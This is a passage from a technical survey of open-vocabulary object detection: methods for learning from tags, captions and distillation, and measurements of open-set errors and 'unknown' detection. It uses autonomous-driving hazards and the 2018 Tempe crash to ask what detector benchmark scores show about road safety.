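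Bilen and Vedaldi found that by far the most important kind of error was boxing part of an object, such as a person's face, instead of the whole. They explain that faces are more distinctive than whole people and vary less in appearance. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 classes, their best system had an average precision (AP) of 94.7 for recognising which images contained a person, but only 10.8 for boxing people. A face fills a small fraction of a standing person's box, so the overlap between the two boxes (IoU) is far below the 0.5 needed for a match, and the result is scored as both a false alarm and a miss. A car might still brake for a box around a face, though it could misjudge how far the person extends into the lane.

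AP was much higher for buses, at 66.7, and the mean over all classes was 39.3, against 31.6 for the best earlier method. A larger network made the problem worse at first, scoring 25.5 where two smaller ones scored about 31. Bilen and Vedaldi attribute this to its ability to recognise a class from small parts. Weighting the proposals by an objectness score and penalising differences between overlapping regions raised its score to 34.8, level with the others. Later methods refined the boxes in rounds. *Object-Aware Instance Labeling for Weakly Supervised Object Detection* (2019) describes one, OICR, in which WSDDN's boxes train a new classifier and that classifier's boxes train the next.

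### Giving the tag to the largest box

Image tags should be more useful to a detector that has already learned from boxes how far a whole object extends. Before 2022, the usual way to combine tags and boxes was to assign an image's tag to the proposal that the detector scored highest for that class. For a class without boxes, those scores are poor, so the detector often trains on the wrong region. It already needs good detections to get the labels that would improve them.

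Detic, the detector of Zhou and colleagues, ignores the scores and gives the tag to the largest proposal in the image. If sₖ is that region's score for class k and c is the tagged class, the loss is

loss = −log σ(s_c) − Σ log(1 − σ(sₖ))

where the sum runs over all classes other than c, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns a score into a probability. Tagged images train only the classification of regions. The proposal network and the branch that adjusts the edges of boxes learn exclusively from images with human-drawn boxes.

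Zhou and colleagues tested Detic on LVIS with the 337 rare classes held out. They added to the training data 1.2 million ImageNet photographs whose tags cover 997 of the LVIS classes, including at least 131 of the held-out ones. They calculated AP by comparing object outlines instead of boxes.

| Training on LVIS | Novel AP |
|---|---|
| Base boxes only | 16.3 |
| Base boxes and tags, with WSDDN's weighting of regions | 15.6 |
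| Base boxes and tags, tag given to the highest-scoring proposal | 20.4 |
| Base boxes and tags, tag given to the whole image | 23.8 |
| Base boxes and tags, tag given to the largest proposal | 24.6 |
| Boxes for all classes, no tags | 25.5 |

This crude rule gains 8.3 points largely because an ImageNet photograph typically shows one large object. On a subset that also has human-drawn boxes, the largest proposal covered the tagged object in 92.8% of cases, compared with 69.0% for the highest-scoring proposal. The largest proposal also changes less during training, so the classifier is trained on much the same region each time. These two advantages do not fully explain the gain, because the whole image always covers the object and never changes, yet using it as the region works slightly worse.

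The way training is divided probably matters as much. Tagged images never train the box edges, so a loose region cannot spoil the detector's boxes. The network also does not select which region receives the tag, so it cannot drift towards faces.

How well the rule works depends on the photographs. When Zhou and colleagues took tags from captioned web images, which often show several objects, novel AP rose only to 19.5. In a dashcam picture tagged "mattress", the largest proposal would often be a truck, and the detector would learn to label trucks as mattresses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can miss small objects and that generalisation has "no guarantees on extreme domains". An engineer could use close-up photographs of mattresses instead, but would then have to check that the detector also recognises a mattress lying flat on asphalt 80 metres away.

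The small difference between 24.6 and 25.5 is not enough to support Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that new classes may not need boxes. The detector with boxes for every class had them in at most ten images for each rare class, while the tags came with about 1,200 images per class. When Zhou and colleagues gave Detic the rare boxes as well as the tags, its AP on those classes rose to 29.7, so even a few boxes still helped.

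The difference is much larger on COCO, which has plenty of boxes for every class. Tags extracted from captions gave an AP of 24.1 on the 17 novel classes, and adding the captions raised it to 27.8, but a detector trained with boxes for all classes scored 60.0. Tags can therefore replace a few boxes, but on this evidence they are a poor substitute for thousands of boxes.

Detic also needs a proposal network that finds unfamiliar objects. With 1,000 proposals per image and an IoU threshold of 0.5, withholding the boxes of the rare classes lowered recall on them only from 79.7% to 78.5%. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the boxes of half of all LVIS classes, recall on those classes fell from 82.2% to 69.6%. When they withheld the other half instead, it fell from 80.8% to 62.9%. They regard this as good generalisation, which it is for a benchmark, but in a car it means that objects unlike those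 in the boxed classes are more likely to get no proposal. Training on more image labels can't help Detic detect an object that has no proposal.

### Copying an image–text model

Detic accepts any class name at test time, because it compares regions with CLIP's embeddings of the names, but its extra training needs pictures that somebody has tagged. Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output, needs no tags, because it uses a model that has already learned from captions. In ViLD, the detector of Gu and colleagues described earlier, the teacher is CLIP. Let vᵣ be CLIP's embedding of the picture cut out around proposal r, and eᵣ the detector's own embedding of that region. The distillation loss over M proposals is

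loss = (1/M) Σᵣ ‖vᵣ − eᵣ‖₁

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two embeddings. This loss needs no labels, so it applies equally to a base object, an unboxed mattress or a patch of wall. A second loss uses the boxes of the base classes. It compares eᵣ with CLIP's embeddings of the base names and with a learned background embedding, and training raises the share of the right one.

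On the rare LVIS classes, the loss on base class names alone gave an AP of 10.1, distillation alone gave 11.2, and the two together gave 16.1. Without distillation, AP fell from 10.1 to 3.0 when Gu and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings of the names with embeddings learned only from text. Much of the detector's ability to recognize classes it had no boxes for in training therefore comes from the images and captions CLIP was trained on. On COCO, with only 48 base classes to learn from, adding distillation raised AP on novel classes from 5.9 to 27.6.

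A better teacher also improves detection of rare classes. With a larger detector, changing the teacher from a large version of CLIP to ALIGN, another image–text model, raised rare-class AP from 21.7 to 26.3. This is good evidence for the scaling argument because the detector was trained on the same boxes with both teachers.

Distillation assumes that a model trained on whole images can recognise a small piece of one. When CLIP classified cropped regions directly, it scored 18.9 on rare classes, more than the detector trained to imitate it. But that version was about 630 times slower, far too slow for a car. It also depended on the proposal network's objectness scores. Without them, its AP was 13.0, because CLIP tends to give high confidence to badly placed boxes as well as good ones. Distant obstacles are also a problem because they fill few pixels, and enlarging the crop adds no detail.

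The two losses also interfere with each other, and adding distillation lowered AP on frequent classes from 32.5 to 28.3. A version that keeps separate embeddings for the two losses recovered about half of this drop, reaching 30.3 on frequent classes and 16.6 on rare ones. An engineer who wants better detection of mattresses may therefore have to accept either slightly worse detection of more common objects or a more complicated network.

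### Boxes drawn by machines

Even with distillation, the training images come from a dataset of about 100,000 photographs annotated with bounding boxes. Training a detector on millions of web images requires a program to draw the boxes. *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made this possible by treating detection as phrase grounding, the task of finding the region that a phrase refers to.

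Their detector, GLIP, receives its class list as a single text, such as "mattress. truck. traffic light." A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an embedding pⱼ for each. The image network computes an embedding oᵢ for each region. For each region i and token j, the loss pushes σ(oᵢ · pⱼ) toward 1 if the token belongs to the phrase for the object in region i, and toward 0 otherwise. At test time, a region's confidence for "traffic light" is the average of σ(oᵢ · pⱼ) over the phrase's tokens.

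Before computing these scores, GLIP exchanges information between the image and the text over several layers. A region's embedding therefore depends on the names in the list, so adding a name may change the scores of the others.

A caption and a class list now have the same form, so GLIP can learn from both. To make use of web data, Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

- They trained a first version of GLIP, the teacher.
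- They collected 24 million captioned images from the web, and a parser picked out the noun phrases in each caption.
- The teacher looked for each phrase in its image. Li and colleagues kept the boxes with a confidence above 0.5, which came to 78.1 million boxes with 58.4 million different phrases.
- A larger student model trained on these images and on 3 million with human annotations.

The student can learn names that the teacher has barely learned, because the caption supplies the name and the teacher only has to locate the object. In one example, the teacher locates the syringes and the vial in a photograph whose caption mentions "a small vial of vaccine". This works if captions describe what is visible and the teacher's confident boxes are mostly right. The student also inherits some of the teacher's weaknesses. If the teacher detects a mattress with a confidence of only 0.4, that box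 never reaches the student, and a mattress that the caption does not mention gets no box at all.

The student reached an AP of 26.9 over all LVIS classes without training on any COCO images. Its AP on the rare classes was 17.1 in the comparison by Minderer and colleagues. Li and colleagues state that they excluded no classes from training and expected the web data to cover many rare ones, so 17.1 is not a score on held-out classes.

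OWL-ViT, a detector by Minderer and colleagues, is first trained on web data without boxes. This stage uses a contrastive loss like that of OVR-CNN, but each image has one embedding for the whole picture rather than separate embeddings for its regions. In the second stage, the network predicts a box and an embedding for each small patch of the image. A matching procedure pairs every human-drawn box with one prediction, and the loss again treats whether each name fits the box as a separate yes-or-no decision. Unlike GLIP, OWL-ViT processes image and text separately until the final comparison, so it can search for thousands of names at once.

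OWL-ViT did better on rare classes when the boxes in the second stage were more varied. Its rare-class AP was 25.6 with boxes for the LVIS base classes only and 31.2 with boxes from Objects365 and Visual Genome, even though Minderer and colleagues had deleted every box labelled with the name of a rare LVIS class. AP over all classes hardly changed (34.7 and 34.6), so the gain was in classes without boxes. The datasets may still contain boxes for closely related classes, which may explain some of the gain.

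More web data did not always improve detection. As Minderer and colleagues lengthened the first stage, detection improved up to a point and then got worse, even while the model kept getting better at classifying whole images. With larger networks and better training on boxes, this decline started later. The second stage can also damage what the model learned in the first. When the text part of the network learned from boxes as fast as the image part, rare-class AP dropped by 8.5 points.

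Later detectors combine these ideas. OWLv2 trains on the boxes that its teacher, OWL-ViT, draws in web images. Grounding DINO applies GLIP's region–phrase training to a newer type of detector. YOLO-World uses a similar loss in a small, fast network and computes the class-name embeddings in advance, which makes it attractive for cameras with limited computing power.

*VL-SAM-v3* (2026) reports a rare-class AP of 30.3 for OWL-ST, the self-training method behind OWLv2, and 10.1 for small versions of both Grounding DINO and GLIP. OWL-ST starts from CLIP, and the networks also differ in other ways, so these scores do not show how much of the difference comes from the amount of web data.

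### Rare-class scores in 2026

The detectors above all predate 2025. The best published results have since improved considerably, and on LVIS at least one detector now does at least as well on held-out classes as on base classes. *ExDet* (2026) reports an AP of 40.1 on the held-out rare classes, 37.0 on common classes and 38.2 on frequent ones. In 2021, ViLD scored 16.1 on rare classes and 28.3 on frequent ones.

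This result makes it hard to argue that these detectors still cannot detect classes without boxes. It does not show that a detector does better without boxes, because the groups contain different objects and may differ in difficulty. Most of the score comes from the detector that *ExDet* builds on, which uses a large version of CLIP adapted to image regions and reached 37.2 without *ExDet*'s method.

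*VL-DINO* (2026) reports a higher score on rare classes, 41.8, but uses Fixed AP, which limits the number of boxes per class over the whole test set, whereas ordinary LVIS AP limits the number per image. Over all classes, the same detector scores 40.2 in Fixed AP and 38.1 in ordinary AP, so the choice of metric alone changes the score by about two points.

The choice of test images can matter more. OWL-ST has an AP of 38.3 on rare classes on "minival", a subset of the LVIS validation set, which is eight points higher than on the full set. *VL-SAM-v3* has an AP of 47.7 on minival, but over all classes. The published figures therefore do not establish which detector is best.

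Network size further complicates the comparison. *Partition, Refine, and Detect* (Zhang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare-class AP of 37.0 for its detector, PR-OVD, and 34.9 for the closest competitor, CLIPSelf. Its results table lists both with the smaller of two common CLIP networks, but its description of the experiments names the larger one. The figures in *ExDet* imply the same 34.9 for CLIPSelf with the larger network, so the table is probably wrong. CLIPSelf with the smaller network scored 25.4 in the reruns described earlier, so an auditor who relied on the table could overestimate its score by almost ten points.

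The best 2025 result in the same table for a detector with ResNet-50, a much smaller network, is 25.0. ViLD scored 16.1 with the same type of network, so training methods have improved too. But a car has limited computing power, so the relevant score is the one for the network it can run.

Papers vary in what they disclose about training data. *LV-OSD* (2026) sets a good example by listing each detector's training data next to its score. Some of the detectors it compares used only the base classes of LVIS, others added ImageNet photographs, and two are listed with all of LVIS. *InterHier* (2026) tests its method with and without ImageNet tags, which are still a common addition four years after Detic. The boxes and tags are thus fairly well documented, but less is known about the captions because many of these detectors depend on CLIP, whose image–text training pairs OpenAI has not released.

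### Which classes are still novel?

Image tags cost less than bounding boxes, and the evidence suggests that they can substantially improve detection of novel classes. In the controlled comparison by Zhou and colleagues, adding tags raised average precision (AP) on novel classes by half with no new boxes. An engineer who knows that mattresses fall off trucks can collect a thousand tagged photographs before the car goes on sale, and should probably draw boxes on a few dozen of them. The COCO results suggest that full labelling would still be much better for the few hazards that matter most.

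Supporters can also reply that, even if the "novel" classes were in the training data all along, the people in the car are no less safe because the detector has seen mattresses before. Training on as many hazards as possible is sensible, and the web shows far more of them than any dataset annotated with bounding boxes. This is sound engineering, but it limits what can be concluded from a high rare-class AP. The score is then evidence that the detector finds uncommon things that people have photographed and named, but much weaker evidence about how it handles an object that was missing from the web data or appeared there only under another name.

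These training methods also make it harder to apply the usual definition of a novel class as one without boxes in the training data. WSDDN trains without any boxes, so every class would count as novel. A held-out class in Detic still meets the definition, although its training photographs may have been chosen because they show that object. GLIP's web data may contain thousands of machine-made boxes labelled "mattress", in which case the class is novel only if machine-made boxes don't count. Deleting the human-drawn boxes may then make little difference to detection accuracy. When Minderer and colleagues left the boxes of rare classes in the training data of a smaller OWL-ViT, rare-class AP rose by only 0.2 points.

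PR-OVD receives the names of the novel classes before training. A language model writes descriptions of them, and an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures for the detector to learn from. Zhang, Teng and colleagues say that other recent work also provides the names. The pictures add only 0.8 points to the rare-class AP, and an engineer can make them only for hazards already on a list. For a mattress, an auditor would need to know whether the training data included its name, captioned or tagged photographs, generated pictures, machine-made boxes or human-drawn boxes. The term "novel" now rules out, at most, the human-drawn boxes.

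## The case against relying on a list of class names

Captions, tags and web images widen the range of objects that a detector can name, but on the road it still picks from the names that an engineer put on its class list. Whether that list holds thirty names or a thousand, it may omit "mattress" even if the training data contained thousands of pictures of mattresses. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that this makes the list the main source of unknown objects. They define an object as unknown if its class is missing from the list, whereas earlier research used the term for objects whose class was missing from the training data.

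Suppose a region shows a mattress, and the dot product of its embedding is 4 with "mattress", 2 with "traffic barrier" and 0 with both "car" and "truck". With all four names listed, OVR-CNN's formula for p(k) gives "mattress" a probability of 0.84 and "traffic barrier" 0.11. If the engineer leaves out "mattress", the region's embedding stays the same, but the probability of "traffic barrier" rises to exp(2) / (1 + exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(0)) = 0.71. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the car reports a barrier. If the dot products with the three remaining names were all −2, background would get 0.71, and the car would report nothing.

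An unlisted object therefore gets a wrong name or no box. Detectors such as Detic score each name separately, so leaving out "mattress" does not change the score of "traffic barrier". Further training on captions could strengthen the match between an image region containing a mattress and the name "mattress", but this has no effect while that name is off the list. It could also weaken the region's match with "traffic barrier", which would make that wrong name less likely. Experiments are needed to measure how far existing training has done this.

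### A test in which every box is an error

The false positives in an ordinary COCO test are a poor measure of open-set errors, because they also include duplicates, badly placed boxes and confusions between listed classes. Miller and colleagues isolated the open-set errors by running each image through the detector twice. In the first run, they gave the detector all 80 COCO names and collected the boxes with the right name and an IoU of at least 0.5. In the second run, they removed the name of every class that appears in the image. Given a photograph of a dog on a sofa, for example, the detector searches for the other 78 classes. If the labels are complete, none of those classes is present, and every box it returns is an open-set error.

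They then pool the correct boxes from the first run with the errors from the second and check whether a confidence threshold can separate them. One measure is the precision at the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct boxes. Another is the share of correct boxes kept at the threshold that gives 95% precision.

Miller and colleagues tested seven open-vocabulary detectors, including OVR-CNN, ViLD and Detic, on 4,952 COCO images. The detectors averaged between about 20 and 300 open-set errors per image. The higher figures overstate the problem. Miller and colleagues set no minimum confidence, and four of the seven detectors averaged exactly 100 or exactly 300 errors, which suggests a cap on the number of boxes. Many of these boxes probably have too little confidence for a car to act on them.

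The precision figures are more informative because they take confidence into account. When the detectors kept 95% of their correct boxes, precision was between 5.9% and 21.9%. That means about 10 errors per image for VLDet, the best of the seven, and about 48 for OV-DETR, the worst. When the threshold was raised to reach 95% precision, the detectors kept only 16.3% to 48.5% of their correct boxes. An engineer who wants to trust the names would therefore lose more than half of the objects the detector had found and named correctly. These percentages exclude objects that the detector missed in the first run. OVR-CNN, for example, had 13,544 correct boxes in images with 36,781 labelled objects.

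Miller and colleagues ran the same test on image classifiers, which give one name to a whole picture, and found them too confident in wrong names, whereas the detectors had too little confidence in right ones. This fits the evidence that training a detector to treat unlabelled objects as background lowers its confidence, so fixing that problem might also make open-set errors easier to reject.

Still, the precision figures do not predict how often a car's detector would be wrong. The second run removes the names of all the labelled objects in the picture, whereas most objects on a road are cars, people and signs that any sensible list includes. COCO also has many related classes, so a detector without "dog" on its list can still label a dog "cat", while a car's list might have no class similar to a mattress. The test also counts boxes rather than objects. Several boxes may lie on one object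 and others on a bare wall, so the totals do not give the share of unlisted objects that receive a wrong name or no box, which an auditor would want to know.

The test shows that a good benchmark score can't replace measuring open-set errors. ViLD had the highest mAP of the seven detectors, 46.4, but was the worst at separating correct boxes from errors. VLDet, which had an mAP of 40.6, separated them best.

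All seven detectors date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't include recent models trained on web-scale data with machine-made boxes. The results are good evidence that broad image–text training did not remove the problem in that generation. An auditor can repeat the test on newer detectors using any dataset with complete labels, because the test doesn't require access to the training data.

### Longer lists, stricter thresholds and decoy names

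Adding more names is the simplest remedy, but Miller and colleagues found that as the list grew, image classifiers on ImageNet became less accurate and worse at recognising unlisted objects. The added names came from WordNet and were related to the existing classes, though not too closely. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with detectors, but OVR-CNN's novel AP was lower when the base names were added to its list, which suggests that adding names makes detectors worse too.

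A list of class names cannot cover hazards that nobody thought of, and listing every noun would give the detector thousands more wrong labels it could assign to a pedestrian. Adding the names of known hazards is still sensible, even if the detector then confuses them with one another more often, because a car should brake for a mattress and a bed alike.

A stricter confidence threshold also helps only a little. Miller and colleagues compared three measures of confidence: the similarity between a region and its best-matching name, that name's share of the total probability, and entropy, which is low when one name has nearly all the probability. The best measure depended on the detector. With 95% of correct boxes kept, OVR-CNN did best with similarity, at a precision of 15.3%, and ViLD did best with entropy, at 8.4%. A stricter threshold will probably also discard detections of novel classes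 most often, because their confidence is lower.

Another option is to add decoys to the list and have the detector reject any region that matches a decoy better than any real name. Most of the seven detectors already have one such decoy, the background embedding. Miller and colleagues added up to 100 more, either random strings of letters such as "braxl" or random vectors distributed roughly like the real names' embeddings. The table gives results for three of the detectors, with precision again measured at the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct boxes.

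| Detector | Decoys added | Open-set errors | Correct boxes | Precision (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | none | 1,485,600 | 15,818 | 5.9 | 43.0 |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 239,118 | 13,433 | 27.0 | 40.1 |
| ViLD | none | 1,485,600 | 16,011 | 7.5 | 46.4 |
| ViLD | 100 random words | 1,088,725 | 15,772 | 2.7 | 47.3 |
| Detic | none | 495,200 | 14,670 | 8.1 | 39.1 |
| Detic | 100 random words | 265,373 | 14,287 | 11.5 | 38.8 |
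| Detic | 5 random vectors | 6,346 | 10,070 | 74.5 | 30.6 |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 0 | 371 | 100.0 | 0.7 |

Decoy class names help OV-DETR most, removing 84% of its errors but also 15% of its correct boxes. With ViLD, they remove a quarter of the errors, but precision falls, probably because they also take probability away from correct boxes. Miller and colleagues looked for a feature of the detectors' design or training that would explain these differences and found no clear one, so an engineer cannot predict whether decoys will help a particular model.

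In Detic's last row, precision is perfect because the model has stopped detecting almost everything. A low number of open-set errors is therefore meaningless to an auditor without the number of objects found. Miller and colleagues concluded that none of the remedies they tried was reliable enough for safety-critical use.

A remedy that worked perfectly in this test could still make the car less safe, because the test counts a rejected box as a success regardless of what happens to it afterwards. If the car's software discards the box, the car ignores an obstacle that it would otherwise have detected under the wrong name. To be useful on a road, the detector has to keep the box and mark it "unknown".

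### Adding an "unknown" answer

An obvious way to get such an answer is to add the word "object" to the list. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with YOLO-World, a newer detector than the seven above, on street scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes. The other names on the list were types of vehicle, so pedestrians and other road users counted as unknown. YOLO-World found 2.1% of the unknown objects and mislabeled unknown objects as vehicles 12,316 times.

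Their own method, OVOW, leaves YOLO-World's network unchanged and adds two parts. One replaces the word "object" with a better embedding for unknown things. If w₀ is the embedding of "object" and w̄ is the average embedding of the known class names, the new embedding is

w_unknown = w₀ − α w̄ / ‖w̄‖

where α sets the strength of the correction. "Object" matches cars as well as mattresses, and subtracting the average of the known names shifts it towards things that do not resemble the known classes. This is meant for objects that would otherwise get no box.

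The other part deals with regions matched to the wrong name. For each known class, a small additional network learns to map examples of that class close to a fixed point, called an anchor, and everything else away from it. If a region matches the name "truck" but lies far from every anchor, OVOW marks it as unknown.

| Version | Unknown objects found (%) | Unknown objects misnamed (count) |
|---|---|---|
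| YOLO-World with "object" on the list | 2.1 | 12,316 |
| New unknown embedding only | 24.5 | 18,241 |
| Anchors only | 28.8 | 1,653 |
| Both (OVOW) | 45.5 | 1,724 |

Unlike unmodified YOLO-World, all three modified versions also tune the embeddings of the known names on boxes from nuScenes, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to street scenes. But the number of misnamed objects drops sharply only in the versions with anchors, so the anchors clearly contribute to that drop.

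A recall of 45.5% is a great improvement on 2.1%, but it still leaves more than half of the unknown objects without an "unknown" box. OVOW reached 73.5% on a benchmark of everyday photographs, so results on such pictures overstate how well it works on a street. The unknown objects in the street test are also ordinary road users with labels in the dataset, and the test does not cover a mattress or a fallen ladder unless somebody labelled one. The reported measures do not count how often OVOW marks empty road as an unknown object, which matters a great deal if the car brakes for unknown objects.

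Li and colleagues warn that a low count of misnamed objects can mislead when a detector makes very few predictions. One older method in their comparison misnamed only 28 unknown objects at a later stage of the benchmark, but it found 0.0% of the unknown objects there.

In *OOVDet*, Su, Huang and Chen (2026) train a detector with an "unknown" class although they have no pictures of unknown objects. They add noise to the embeddings of the known names and use a sample that is unlikely to belong to any known class as the embedding for "unknown". They also take the regions of the training images that the detector is least certain about and treat them as examples of unknown objects. An additional loss pushes these regions away from the dense clusters formed by known objects.

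On a version of COCO with 40 listed and 40 unlisted classes, OOVDet found 27.6% of the unlisted objects, compared with 16.8% for RegionCLIP, the detector it builds on. It also cut the number of unlisted objects given a wrong name by about half, from 8,252 to 4,222. A much simpler method in the same comparison, which scores uncertainty with a standard formula, misnamed 4,278 unlisted objects and found 21.6% of them. Most of the reduction in wrong names therefore does not seem to require OOVDet's more elaborate training.

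OOVDet is also very sensitive to the width of the kernel it uses to estimate how densely known objects cluster. On a smaller benchmark, recall of unlisted objects was 0.3% at a width of 0.3, 56.4% at the chosen value of 0.8, and 73.3% at 0.9. An engineer would need labelled examples of unlisted objects to find a good value, and would not know whether it suits other kinds of hazards. Su and colleagues show results on road obstacles only as example pictures, so the figures above are not evidence about driving.

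*Beyond Known Objects*, by Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), examines whether an ordinary detector that covers only the 80 COCO classes already contains information about objects outside those classes. For each bounding box, the paper's method, NAN-SPOT, adds up the absolute values of the numbers in the detector's last hidden layer and divides the sum by how many of those numbers are positive. A small classifier combines the result with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box to estimate whether the box contains an object of any kind. If the box probably contains an object but no class has enough confidence, NAN-SPOT reports an unknown object.

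The classifier trains in about two minutes on some 400 images, and the detector itself does not change. On COCO-Open, a test set that Zhang and colleagues labelled themselves, NAN-SPOT found 39.2% of unknown objects and misnamed unknown objects 308 times. Of four earlier methods, the one with the highest recall found 37.6%, misnamed unknown objects 1,855 times, and took well over a hundred hours to train. These recall figures are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so they undercount objects that the detector located only roughly, and a rough box may be enough for a car to brake.

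These results support the view that a detector has learned more than its class list shows. They also show how much incomplete labels can inflate a detector's measured recall. COCO-Open uses nearly the same images as an older test set, but Zhang and colleagues raised the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853. NAN-SPOT's recall was 48.1% with the old labels and 39.2% with the new ones, presumably because the first annotators had labelled the more conspicuous objects. An auditor who tests a detector's "unknown" answers should therefore check who labelled the unknown objects and how thoroughly.

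None of these methods comes close to finding every unlisted object, and their scores cannot be ranked because the tests differ. Like decoys, they are a real improvement because they make wrong names less common. For a safety case, though, the number of objects that still get no "unknown" box is a larger obstacle than wrong names.

### Does a car need the right name?

The attention to names is arguably misplaced, because a car should not hit a mattress, whatever it is called. If the detector calls it a traffic barrier, Miller and colleagues count an open-set error, but the car brakes and nobody gets hurt. On this view, safety depends on detecting objects and naming them is only a convenience, so engineers should use a class-agnostic detector, which draws boxes around objects of any kind, or a lidar, which measures the distance to surfaces by timing reflected laser pulses.

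This reply is strong for stationary obstacles in the lane, because their position and size give the car most of the information it needs. It is weaker when the car mistakes an obstacle for something harmless, since a car might reasonably drive over a mattress that it takes for a plastic bag. The reply also assumes that something detects every obstacle. Detic's proposals missed about a fifth of the objects in the held-out LVIS classes, even with 1,000 boxes per image, which is far too many for a car to brake for. Lidar may do better, and a fatal crash in 2018 offers a test of whether detecting an object with lidar is enough.

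### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar and cameras. Its software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", a category for unknown objects. It did not use an open-vocabulary detector.

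According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) reconstruction of what the system recorded, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. Both detections came in good time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
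| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The classification affected the prediction in two ways. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system used an object's class to assign it a goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the SUV's path. The system also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. It measured a person moving towards its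 lane for more than four seconds, but because the class kept changing, it repeatedly predicted the person's path without the earlier positions.

The car still had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at about 45 mph. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could reach that level. Under these limits, stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres, excluding processing delays. The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it could no longer stop the car within those limits.

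The crash counts against the idea that detecting an obstacle is always enough, because two kinds of sensor had detected the woman and the car still did not brake for her. But "pedestrian" was one of the available classes, so the crash is not an example of a missing class name. The system may not have needed the right class either. If it had kept her earlier positions when her class changed, it might have predicted that she would cross the car's lane even while classifying her as a bicycle. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

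Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own assessment, and the software had changed in many ways, so the result cannot be used to separate the benefit of a correct class name from the benefit of a continuous tracking history.

The class "other" is the most troubling detail for detectors that can label an object "unknown". The system already had the kind of label that OVOW, OOVDet and NAN-SPOT are designed to provide, and it used that label several times. Each time, the rest of the software treated the object as stationary, an error that better detection of unknown objects would not have corrected.

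Concern about false alarms also contributed to the car's slow response. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, the car travelled roughly 19 metres during that second. A class-agnostic detector that finds more obstacles but raises many more false alarms could lead engineers to add similar delays. The number of false alarms is therefore part of the evidence on whether detecting an obstacle without identifying its class is enough.

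The NTSB did not blame the crash on recognition alone. The operator was watching a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The system was not designed to brake hard to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and the NTSB criticised the company's safety culture.

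Volvo simulated how its emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, even though it started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact time. This suggests that responding late to an object already on a collision path can save a life, and that an independent braking system can make up for another system's poor prediction. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo's system also recognises pedestrians and cyclists, so it does not test whether a system can detect an object without classifying it.

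### Evidence that finding is enough

Whether a car needs the correct class name for an object depends on the object and on how the software uses the name. For a mattress lying in the lane, a correctly placed bounding box may be enough. For a person walking towards the lane, the software needs a record of movement that continues even if the assigned class name changes. A child standing at the kerb has not moved yet, so the car can prepare for a sudden step into the road only if the software recognises that the person is a child.

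An auditor can test this by replaying recorded drives through the car's planning software and changing only the names. The replays could label every object "unknown", give objects plausible wrong names, or change the names every half second, as happened in Tempe. If the planned speed and path remain safe in every replay, the safety case for those situations can rest on the detector finding objects, even if it misnames them. If the software plans to drive on when a pedestrian becomes "unknown", the developer needs either to show that the detector names pedestrians correctly or to change the planning software.

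This replay assumes that the detector has found the object, so the auditor also needs to measure the share of real obstacles, including unlisted ones, that get a box with any class name at the threshold in use. A box should count only if it appears while the car can still stop. At 45 mph and with the Tempe vehicle's braking limits, the obstacle must be at least 42 metres away, plus the distance the car travels before the software commands braking.

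The auditor should also measure false alarms at the same threshold, over hours of ordinary driving, because needless braking can cause a collision from behind. Uber's test vehicles were hit from behind 25 times while driving themselves in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. These NTSB figures are a reason to treat unnecessary braking as a risk, although they do not link the collisions to false alarms.

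Most open-set errors matter little for a car if its developer can show that it misses few obstacles, raises few false alarms and plans safely without naming objects correctly. For unlisted objects, the detectors discussed here have not met the first condition, few missed obstacles.

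## Were the novel classes really unseen?

An engineer can prepare for known hazards by adding their names to the detector's class list. Most of the evidence that the detector will then find them comes from its scores on a benchmark's novel classes. Those scores predict how well it will detect an added hazard only if it learned as much about that hazard in training as it did about the novel classes. An auditor therefore needs to know what the training data contained besides box annotations.

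### Four meanings of "unseen"

A researcher who calls mattresses unseen could mean any of four things:

- Nobody drew boxes around mattresses in the training images.
- No training image has the tag "mattress".
- No caption in the training data mentions a mattress, under that name or another.
- No training image shows a mattress or anything that looks much like one, whatever text comes with it.

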